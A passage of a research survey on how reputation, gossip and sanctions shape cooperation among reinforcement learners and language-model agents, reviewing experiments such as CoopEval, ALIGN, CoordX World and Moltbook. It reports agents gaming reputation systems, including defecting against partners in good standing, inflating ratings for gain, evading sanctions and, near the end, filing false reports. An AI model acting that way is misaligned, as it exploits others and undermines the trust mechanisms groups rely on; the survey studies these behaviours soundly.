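3. A sees its own rating of B and gives B 0.500.

A's total reward is −0.503 + 1.118 − 0.500 = 0.115. Its first gift lowered this total directly but also influenced C's rating, and therefore the gift from B, who was not there when A gave to C. A's rating of B also affected the total, because it influenced how much A gave in the last step. In a longer game, each of these effects would lead to further ratings and gifts. Lin and colleagues call the task of tracing all of them the "influence attribution problem".

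Trial and error handles such chains badly. Suppose that C's rating of A rises by 0.8 for each extra unit A gives, that B's gift to A rises by 0.9 for each extra unit of rating, and that each unit B gives is worth 2 to A. Giving one extra unit then brings A 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, more than the 1 it loses. If A tries giving 0.1 more, its net gain is 0.044. But A's total reward also depends on whom it meets and how others have rated them. If these make the total vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, A needs about 1,500 trials of each gift size to detect the gain with any confidence, whereas the immediate loss of 0.1 shows up in every trial. A's policy also changes as it learns, so its early trials soon go out of date.

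The problem is milder for learners that can see their own label, such as Geng and colleagues' Q-learners. A learner has much more to trace when several agents give graded ratings and it also rates others.

### Calculating the effect instead of sampling it

A could skip the 1,500 trials if it knew how strongly C's rating responds to gifts and how strongly B's gifts respond to ratings. It could then multiply the two responses, as in the example:

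change in A's reward = [−c + b × (B's response to A's rating) × (C's response to A's gift)] × change in A's gift

Lin and colleagues' method, the reciprocity gradient, extends this calculation to chains of any length. For two agents i and j with reputations sᵢ and sⱼ, it uses

total effect of sᵢ on sⱼ = direct effect of sᵢ on sⱼ + Σ (direct effect of sₖ on sⱼ) × (total effect of sᵢ on sₖ)

where the sum covers every other agent k. Standard software can calculate all these effects together by starting from the final reward and working backwards. The result is a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the learner's policies to raise its reward. The reward itself contains no bonus for a good reputation.

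The learner can't inspect the other agents, so it has to estimate how they will respond. It first plays some games and records the gifts and ratings that everyone can see. It then trains two small networks for each of the other agents, one to predict gifts and one to predict ratings. Next, it keeps these networks fixed and replays its record of who met whom, with the networks in place of the other agents. It adjusts its own policies to raise its reward in the replay, then returns to real games and collects new data.

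In the main test, the learner faced two agents whose policies never changed. One gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high, and the other never gave anything. To do well, the learner had to be selective in both giving and rating, since its ratings affected how generous the first agent was. With b = 10 and c = 1, the benchmark for full cooperation was an average payoff of 2.25 per interaction. The comparison methods, DPG, DDPG and TD3, are standard algorithms that estimate the value of actions from sampled rewards.

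| Method | Payoff | Share of benchmark | Runs with selective giving and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient | 2.225 | 99% | 20 of 20 |
| DPG | 1.81 | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 1.55 | 69% | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 1.54 | 69% | 0 of 10 |

The standard methods learned to give everyone the same amount and the same rating. That amount was close to zero according to the paper's main text, but the full amount according to its appendix. LR2 also treated everyone alike, but Lin and colleagues ran it with its published code's default setting, which adds reputation to the reward instead of multiplying the payoff by it.

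### How far the 99% extends

The reciprocity gradient did less well in other tests. Lin and colleagues tested it against two agents that followed stern judging, with the learner's ratings fixed and only its giving trained. The learner first needed 100 episodes of random play, because otherwise it saw too little of how the others responded to unusual behaviour. Even then, it learned to give selectively in only 7 of 10 runs, and its average payoff was 2.81 against a benchmark of 4.5. Its model of the others also overestimated its payoff by about 1.0 per interaction. For a test that trained only the learner's ratings, the paper reports a result of about 66% of the benchmark in one place and 96% in another.

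Repeated meetings also contributed to the 99%. When each agent could give to each of the others only once per episode, the payoff in the main test fell to 80% of the benchmark, and in all seven runs the learner ended up giving every donor the same rating. The gradient for its ratings was about a fifth as strong as before. The standard methods reached 62% to 69% under the same conditions, so the reciprocity gradient still did better, but by a smaller margin. The method therefore had the most trouble learning to rate when agents rarely met again, which is when reputation is most useful.

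The comparison may also understate what trial and error can do. The standard methods' value estimates used the same inputs as the policies, and for the decision whether to give, that input was the recipient's reputation. If the estimates had also included the learner's own reputation, they could have counted a better reputation as a benefit of giving, as Geng and colleagues' Q-learners do.

The method did work in larger groups. With up to 30 agents, about half of them conditional givers and the rest defectors, the learner's payoff ranged from 1.90 to 2.32. But each group still had only one learner, and the other agents' policies stayed fixed.

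### Learning to rate and to act together

COOPER, the method proposed by Song and colleagues, lets every agent learn at the same time. Nobody tells the agents what a high rating means or which acts deserve one. Each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. Three components then operate in turn:

- The gossip module combines the agent's ratings with its neighbours'.
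- The policy chooses an action, using the updated ratings.
- The interaction module revises the partner's rating, using the last two games between them.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the agent is doing:

loss = reward loss + λ₁ × conformity loss + λ₂ × entropy term

The reward loss is −Σ A log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken and A is how much better things went than the agent expected. Reducing this loss makes successful actions more likely. Because the ratings are inputs to π, it also adjusts the two modules that produce them. The conformity loss is the squared distance between the agent's ratings after gossip and its neighbours' average ratings. The entropy term is meant to keep the agent exploring. Song and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 when a COOPER agent joined a group with existing norms, but to 0 when all the agents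 were learning together, so the norms that emerged there did not result from pressure to conform.

During training, the policy receives the ratings from after the game. These reflect recent events, but they also already reflect the action whose probability the training is adjusting. During play, the policy has only the ratings from before the game.

In the donation game, ten agents met in random pairs for 50 steps per episode, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. All ratings started at 0. Cooperation reached 73% in a scale-free network, where a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. In all three types of network that Song and colleagues tried, COOPER agents cooperated more than LR2 agents and agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

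The second test was the coin game, in which two agents of different colours move around a 5 × 5 grid where coins of either colour appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. The agents' combined score rises by 1 point per coin if each takes only its own colour, but by an average of zero if both take every coin they can. COOPER improved cooperation only moderately in this game. Song and colleagues suggest that agents need more information about past games or reputations.

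Cooperation in the donation game depended on both rating modules. Without the interaction module, the agents never learned to cooperate, because their gossip was unrelated to what anyone had done. Removing the gossip module noticeably reduced cooperation, because each agent could then learn about others only by playing with them. This drop was most evident in scale-free networks.

Cooperation in scale-free networks also depended on the size of the group and the starting ratings:

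| Agents | Starting ratings | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 73% |
| 30 | 0 | 40% |
| 60 | 0 | 34% |
| 10 | −1 | 56% |
| 10 | Random | 48% |
| 10 | 1 | 38% |

Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to cross larger networks. The average distance between two agents is about 1.6 links in a group of 10 and about 3 in a group of 60. The larger groups had no more training steps than the small one, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets experimenters set how far gossip travels, from nowhere to the whole population, which would allow a more direct test of their explanation. The agents in this system use fixed assessment rules, and their reputations affect their rewards.

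### A norm of taking turns

The ratings that emerged worked differently from ordinary reputations. In a fully connected network, where every agent hears every other agent's gossip, an agent lowered its rating of a partner by about 1 after cooperating with that partner and raised it by about 1 after defecting. It cooperated with partners rated above −0.3, defected against those rated below −0.6, and could do either with those in between.

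If two such agents start with ratings of 0, both cooperate and each earns 0.2. Their ratings of each other then fall to −1, so next time both defect and earn nothing, and the ratings return to 0. They therefore cooperate every other time and earn half of what they would by always cooperating.

Song and colleagues argue that no agent can gain by breaking this pattern. In their example, an agent defects when it should cooperate and earns 0.5 instead of 0.2. It then returns to the rule, cooperates while its partner defects, and loses 0.3. Its total over the two games is 0.2, the same as if it had followed the rule throughout.

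But an agent that never returns to the rule does better. As the paper describes the rule, an agent's rating of its partner changes with the agent's own moves, so it keeps cooperating every other time even if the partner always defects. The defector averages 0.25 per game, while an agent that follows the rule averages 0.1. Gossip or the agents' views of their own reputations, which this description leaves out, might provide some protection. Without that protection, the rating mostly reflects whose turn it is to be generous and gives little information about how the partner has behaved.

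Agents in different positions in a scale-free network learned different norms. Those with many neighbours took turns in much the same way. Those with few neighbours cooperated only some of the time if both sides had cooperated in the previous game. Otherwise, they always cooperated. All these agents received the same training, so the same learning rule can produce different norms in different parts of a group.

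### Letting low-reputation agents explore more

Reputation can also guide learning without any attempt to trace its effects. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, use it to set how often a Q-learner tries a random action. An agent's exploration rate is

ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh[η × (own reputation − neighbours' average) / 100])

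where reputations run from 0 to 100, ε₀ is the basic rate, and tanh is a function that keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With ε₀ = 0.02 and η = 1, an agent whose reputation is 50 points below its neighbours' average explores on about 12% of its turns. One that is 50 points above explores on about 0.3%. A negative η reverses the pattern.

The researchers placed 40,000 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In most tests, mutual cooperation earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 1.6, and all other payoffs were 0. Cooperation normally raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defection lowered it by 1. But an agent with a reputation below 50 gained δ for cooperating, and an agent at 50 or above lost δ for defecting. The Q-learning update was the usual one, with this reward in place of the payoff:

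f = (1 − θ) × payoff + θ × 6.4 × reputation / 100

Here 6.4 is the most an agent can earn in a round, by defecting against four cooperators.

Cooperation rose when agents with low reputations explored more, and fell when they explored less. Setting δ above 1 also increased cooperation, and the two changes worked best together. These effects had the same direction with θ = 0, when reputation did not directly affect reward. Exploring leads habitual defectors to cooperate sometimes and habitual cooperators to defect sometimes, so it helps if the defectors do most of the exploring.

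Part of this increase requires no learning. Half of all random moves are cooperative, so a defector that explores on 12% of its turns cooperates by chance on 6% of all its turns. A cooperator with a high reputation defects by chance on fewer than 0.2% of its turns.

When reputation counts towards reward, it can outweigh the effect of exploration. At θ = 0.6, defecting against four cooperators instead of cooperating with them raises the immediate reward by 0.96, while a perfect reputation adds 3.84 every round. As θ increased, cooperation rose and the exploration rule made less difference. At intermediate values of θ, cooperation levelled off at around 60%, with high-reputation cooperators and low-reputation defectors alternating in a checkerboard pattern. At intermediate values of the basic exploration rate, random defections disrupted groups of cooperators and cooperation dropped sharply.

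### Giving weight to neighbours' payoffs

The model by Zhao and colleagues, in which reputation sets how much neighbours' payoffs count, uses the reward

F = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

where r is the neighbours' average reputation, from 0 to 1. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by a fixed step and defecting lowers it by the same step. If both players cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A lone defector gets 1 + d and a lone cooperator gets −d.

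Cooperating instead of defecting always lowers an agent's own average payoff by d. It raises each neighbour's payoff in their shared game by 1 + d, or by (1 + d)/4 when averaged over that neighbour's four games. Cooperation therefore gives the higher reward when

r × (1 + d)/4 > (1 − r) × d, or r > 4d / (1 + 5d)

At d = 0.3, the neighbours' average reputation must exceed 0.48. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, two cooperating neighbours out of four are enough. Once d reaches one third, the agent needs three cooperating neighbours. Cooperation can therefore persist inside a cluster of cooperators but is hard to start among defectors.

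In simulations with 10,000 agents, everyone cooperated when d was 0.42 or less. At slightly higher values, cooperation collapsed abruptly. Near the tipping point, around d = 0.45 to 0.47, runs with the same settings could end differently. At d = 0.47, some ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on whether a large enough cluster of cooperators survived the early stages. Cooperation could take around 100,000 steps to recover from an early fall, so a shorter experiment would have recorded a failure.

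Cooperation also required a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Fast learners gave too much weight to recent payoffs and settled on defection before reputations had built up. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), which combines payoff and reputation in a single reward, also found that reputation helped less as the learning rate rose and more as the discount factor rose. But the benefit disappeared when the discount factor was very large, or when the learning rate was so small that the advantage of reputation spread too slowly along the boundaries between cooperators and defectors.

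Zhao and colleagues' rule makes an agent give up some of its own payoff to raise its neighbours' payoffs. An agent that counted only its own payoff would earn d more per game by defecting against cooperators. The simulations include no such agents, so they don't show whether the clusters would survive them.

### When the learner gains at the group's expense

An agent that learns how its reputation works may exploit others. Lin and colleagues also tested the reciprocity gradient in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earned 3, mutual defection earned 1, a lone defector earned 5 and a lone cooperator earned 0. Against two agents that followed stern judging, the learner averaged 3.62 per round. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 more than cooperating does, so the learner must have done this in at least 31% of rounds. It sometimes defected against partners in good standing and collected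 the 5 points before its rating fell. Each time, this reduced the pair's combined payoff from 6 to 5.

In other tests, the learner gave every donor the highest possible rating when this made the others more generous towards it. A cooperation rate or an average payoff for the learner alone would not reveal either habit.

Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this behaviour. They placed one COOPER agent in a group with two agents that always cooperated and seven whose behaviour depended on reputation. The COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with the two unconditional cooperators than with the other seven. Song and colleagues explain that always defecting against the unconditional cooperators would have damaged its reputation with the rest of the group.

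The same ability helped the whole group in another of their tests, where the other nine agents defected unless their partner had a rating above 0.5. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate often enough to earn such a rating. When it was well connected, gossip spread its good ratings of the agents that had cooperated with it, and those agents began to cooperate with one another.

These two groups gave the learner different reasons to cooperate, but the other agents could not learn in either. Partners that could learn might stop trusting an agent that defected whenever its reputation allowed, and they might also learn to defect in the same way.

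## How language-model agents react to punishment and gossip

In most experiments with language-model agents, the model's weights never change, and a fine or a complaint reaches the agent only as text in its context. Such an agent can respond faster than a Q-learner, because it can read that fines exist and comply from the first round. But if the text reports the agent's earnings without mentioning the fine that lowered them, the agent has to guess why they fell. How much earnings matter to the agent depends largely on the goal in its prompt.

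### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not, as economists had earlier done with people. Seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined one of the two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, members could then spend up to 20 extra tokens on each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away. If no one spent the extra tokens, each agent earned 40 tokens in a round where everyone free-rode and 52 in a round where everyone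 contributed everything.

In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18, which is enough to make keeping the tokens unprofitable. Each member would still do better by leaving the punishment to the others. The prompts described the rules and recent play but set no goal. The agents' identifiers changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

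| | Tokens contributed | Chose the punishing group | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
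| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

The human figures come from the earlier experiment, and the 93% covers only its final rounds. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, while the other models had five runs each.

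The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the other models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation and can undermine it. In one typical explanation, o1-mini reasoned that it would maximise its payoff by contributing nothing, because nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions.

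However, the table is weak evidence that punishment produced the cooperation. GPT-4o almost never punished and still contributed 13.7 tokens. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the punishing group, but it contributed around 10 tokens whatever happened there. The agents also chose their own groups, so cooperative models may have preferred the one that allowed rewards.

Punishment destroyed a lot of value. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment removes 4 tokens from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. That would be 48.2 for GPT-4o, almost exactly what it earned. It would be 47.5 for o3-mini at high effort, but that model earned only 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if all seven agents had contributed nothing and punished no one.

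These models are nearly two years old, and later models also free-ride without long reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were among the models that consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, though the study's prompts gave them a selfish goal.

### Fines that agents may not have seen

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether punishment raises contributions by running the same game with and without it on six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each per round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. With punishment, agents could then assign one another up to 10 points, each of which took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Among people, this option raised final-round contributions by about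 12 tokens.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Effect of contributing on punishment received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions were slightly lower with punishment at every model size. In the last column, a positive number means that agents that contributed more were punished more, which gives them a reason to contribute less. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but its contributions did not rise either.

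Some human groups punish contributors too, and one explanation is that free-riders who were fined are taking revenge. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Calling the points "deductions", "fees" or just "points" made no consistent difference. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 16.0 tokens with "fees", slightly higher than without punishment.

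Teo warns that the pattern of who was punished was unstable, and that the program counted unreadable answers as zero punishment. The prompts in Teo's appendix raise a more basic doubt, because those that ask for a contribution give only past contributions and earnings. None of them mentions that punishment will follow or lists an earlier fine. If the agents saw nothing more, they could not have anticipated a fine, and could at most have noticed an unexplained drop in earnings. We would then learn little from the experiment about how models respond to punishment they know about.

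The models also adjusted little to one another's contributions. In the games without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round as they reacted to free-riders, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. If the models barely react to what others contribute, they may not react much to being fined by them either.

### An offender that sanctions did not stop

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes CoordX World, a simulated town whose ten agents know about punishment. They work, talk and vote, and can also punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson. They run on the same Grok model, but each has its own written profile. A crime such as intimidation raises the offender's Influence, a score that determines the agent's pay. Victims and witnesses can report crimes, and the town sanctions the offender if the evidence proves the report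 true.

The experimenters compared two kinds of evidence. Witnesses proved a true report only some of the time, at rates taken from Australian crime statistics (49% for intimidation, the most common crime in the town). A signed record of every action proved every true report. In one experiment, agents could report only at the police station, which few bothered to visit. In the next, they could report from anywhere. The table adds up five runs of each version:

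| Evidence | Where agents could report | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Police station | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Witnesses | Police station | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Signed record | Police station | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Witnesses | Anywhere | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Signed record | Anywhere | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

Anchor is an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more of the conflict it had been instructed to create.

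Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agents that received them. But the sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that wanted only Influence. By their rough calculation, an intimidation gained 80 points and a proven report took away 210, so intimidation loses points on average only if the chance of a sanction exceeds 80/210, or 38%. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even with certain proof, and about 34 with witnesses. Anchor's behaviour fits an agent that ignores sanctions, but it also fits one that weighs the expected loss against the gain.

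In both experiments, the other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain. Their own punishment can't explain this, because in the second experiment they received only three sanctions between them. Agents with the signed record also read in their prompts that "a reported crime is always proven", while agents with witnesses read that it might be proven. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. A language model may well respond to the announcement alone. Actual enforcement seems to have mattered less, because the other nine committed more crimes per game day once agents could report from anywhere, even though agents then reported a much larger share of crimes.

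All these comparisons are rough. Across five runs with the signed record and the same rules, the number of crimes ranged from 2 to 123. The runs lasted only two or three game days, and every agent used the same model. The researchers also designed the record-keeping system they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

### Gossip between strangers

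Gossip can replace fines. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ALIGN, a system in which agents play a donation game. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Instead, the recipient writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Before each decision, an agent reads the gossip so far, along with notes on its own experience. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own long-term payoff.

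Zhu and colleagues first work out when cooperation could make sense for such agents. If everyone knows which round is the last, selfish agents refuse to give in that round because giving earns them nothing. They then have no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. In a game with no known end, refusing is still the only stable outcome if agents hear nothing about how others behave. With gossip, cooperation can be stable under much the same condition as for Q-learners with public labels (γ at least c/b). Universal refusal remains stable too, so the theory does not predict which outcome language models will reach.

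These are the percentages of decisions to help in the game with no known end:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 69 |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. With gossip, the two kinds cooperated about equally, averaging 87% and 85%. But in games with a known last round, where cooperation wasn't in their interest, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Cooperation also generally rose with γ, especially among reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative.

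Results varied widely around the averages, with standard errors above 20 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B. The games were also short. The published scores imply that each agent made only four decisions about whether to give per run, although the agents had read that the game had no end. They can't have learned the value of a good reputation from long experience, so they must have worked it out from the description of the game. The cooperative models' explanations do refer to reputation and future help.

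When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the prompt explained which number was good. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages, so the messages did more than record who gave. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners faced the same difficulty with labels that had no fixed meaning, whereas agents that gossip in English already share the meaning of "selfish".

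When the researchers added an agent that always refused to help and never commented, the others helped it less and less as gossip about it spread. Extra hints in the prompt about the game's stable outcomes helped some weaker models cooperate, but were not the main cause of the cooperation.

### When a list of past moves is not enough

Reputation did much worse in CoopEval, the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, where agents saw what a partner had done in the last three rounds but heard no gossip. The study tested three alternatives in the same four dilemmas. In repetition, agents keep the same partners. In mediation, they can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance. Contracts commit agents to pay one another depending on what each does. Agents propose the mediators and contracts themselves, then vote on them. On a scale where 0 is universal defection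 and 1 is full cooperation, the average payoffs were:

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switch to the models that earn most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the moves of earlier partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second column has no figures for reputation because the researchers could not sensibly simulate switching there.

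In theory, every mechanism in the table can support full cooperation between selfish agents. Reputation fell short because agents did not reward partners for cooperating. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. The agents mentioned uncertainty about what others would do in 58% of their explanations. They never appealed to reciprocity, though agents occasionally did under repetition.

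Agents cooperated less when they could see the moves of a partner's earlier partners, although they need this information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also tended to cooperate less when the history covered more rounds. A higher chance of further rounds lowered cooperation too, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts and of what happened in ALIGN.

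Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. ALIGN's agents read a verdict in plain words, whereas CoopEval's agents had to infer one from a list of moves. Zhu and colleagues also report results for one model at a time, so an agent's partners probably reasoned much as it did. CoopEval mixed six models, including GPT-4o, which sometimes chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

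### What models count as good conduct

Gossip also depends on what the gossiper approves of. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) wrote 43,200 short cases in which one person, the donor, helps or refuses to help another, the recipient. They told 21 models what the models had previously thought of the recipient and asked them to call the donor good or bad.

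All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but disagreed about refusing them, which puts their judgments between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended towards simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, but the situation made a bigger difference.

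Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents that judge one another by such rules and copy whoever earns most. With b/c = 5 and public reputations, the cooperation rate was about 96% for rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. With private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule led to almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to image scoring, led to a moderate amount. These figures describe what would happen in a population that followed the rules, since the simulated agents are not language models.

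The researchers also tried to steer the judgments by telling models that their ratings could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. Every model tested moved towards image scoring, although that rule produces less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are public. Agents that gossiped this way would criticise one another for shunning a defector.

### Votes and warnings on Moltbook

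Outside the laboratory, the largest body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Most use OpenClaw, a program that runs on its owner's computer, fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026.

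Votes on the site carried little information. More than half of the posts and 97.3% of the comments received no upvotes, and the comments received only 1,084 downvotes. Post length was barely correlated with upvotes (0.063). Each agent also had a karma score, which was almost unrelated to how much it posted or commented. The agent with the highest score had written only four posts. Agents with high karma attracted more responses, but this could be because the site displayed their posts more prominently.

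Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the lack of voting to the agents' instructions. The checklist included steps for reading the feed, commenting and posting, but the site only encouraged voting. Agents generally ignored such encouragement unless the action was an explicit step, but hard limits on posting changed their behaviour at once. The missing votes therefore reflect an omission from the checklist and don't show that language models can't judge each other's posts.

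Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found some sign of agents correcting one another. In a sample of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, they used word lists to identify posts that urge others to do something (18.4% of posts) and replies that warn against it. Warnings made up a larger share of replies to these posts than to other posts, and insults were rare in both.

The method is crude because words such as "use" and "run" mark even a harmless post as an instruction, and a reply that contains the word "risky" may be agreeing with a warning in the post. Manik and Wang don't quantify the difference in their text, and they could not observe whether any agent changed its behaviour after a warning. Open disagreement was also very rare in the larger dataset. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to classify how comments relate to posts, and it labelled 0.01% of the relations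 as conflict and 64.6% as having no argumentative connection.

Reputations would have been hard to form on Moltbook in any case. The agents kept no memory from one session to the next, and only 3.3% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Among agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had gone silent two days before data collection ended.

### Goals, memory and partners

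Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the different goals their prompts gave the agents. ALIGN's agents pursued their own long-term payoff, so they had a reason to help others because a bad reputation would lose them future gifts. Anchor's goal was conflict. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, so each model supplied its own. Llama 3.3 70B wrote about raising the project's earnings as well as its own, while o1-mini wrote about its own payoff.

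An agent with a selfish goal will cooperate only when it benefits from doing so, and better reasoning helps it work out when that is. This fits the reasoning models' behaviour in ALIGN, where they helped only when there was gossip. It may also explain o1-mini's free-riding. Punishment could have made contributing worthwhile, but agents could avoid it by joining the group without punishment, which o1-mini did 72% of the time.

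The agent also needs information about the sanction and what it was for. The gossip in ALIGN stayed visible throughout the game, while the fines in Teo's experiment may never have appeared in the text. But CoopEval shows that a longer record doesn't always help, and models can overlook evidence they are given, as they often did with other agents' sanctions in NormGym.

A good reputation benefits an agent only if future partners act on it. The Q-learners described earlier gained from helping only when at least about a fifth of their partners acted on reputation. In ALIGN, agents withheld help from known defectors. In CoopEval, agents treated partners who had cooperated before no better than partners with no record, so an agent had no reason to protect its reputation.

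These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which one matters most. Simple experiments could separate them. Changing only Anchor's profile, or only the size of the penalty, would show which of the two kept it offending. Giving CoopEval's mixed population ALIGN's gossip would show whether the words or the similarity of the partners explains the different results.

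### Training on social signals

Training could in principle make a lesson last after the reminder has left the context. Teo found that training can shift cooperation in these games. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, which have had extra training in following requests, made higher opening contributions than the base versions, and no other setting in the study affected opening contributions as much. However, this training was general and did not involve the agents' peers.

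The NormGym researchers came closer when they trained a small model on exercises about norms, but this did little to improve its ability to learn a new norm from the sanctions around it. The agents in *Gossip Agents* do learn from their reputations. In a game where they harvest a shared supply of apples, spreading opinions through gossip led them to fight less and harvest more sustainably. But they are reinforcement learners that move around a grid, so the result may not apply to language models.

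Tewolde and colleagues cite work on fine-tuning language models towards moral decisions. They object that fine-tuning helps only if the model's provider or user chooses to do it. An owner who profits from an agent like Anchor would have no reason to fine-tune it this way.

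## How agents exploit blame and reputation systems

A group that punishes agents based on reports gives its members a new way to hurt one another. An agent that competes for customers gains when a rival loses its place, even if the rival did nothing wrong. In most of the experiments described so far, the game recorded who did what, or the agents' messages about one another were honest. False reports make the record inaccurate, but agents can exploit even an accurate record to some extent. For example, a COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with partners that always cooperated.

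### False reports

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied false reports among language-model agents in three simulated settings:

- Marketing: 16, 32 or 64 agents advertise products on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best.
- Chatbots: agents answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- Fishing: 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, which collapses if fewer than 100 remain.

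Each agent's prompt lists the norms of its setting, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and lets it report other agents that break them. A run lasts up to 15 rounds, and an agent that the system removes earns nothing more.

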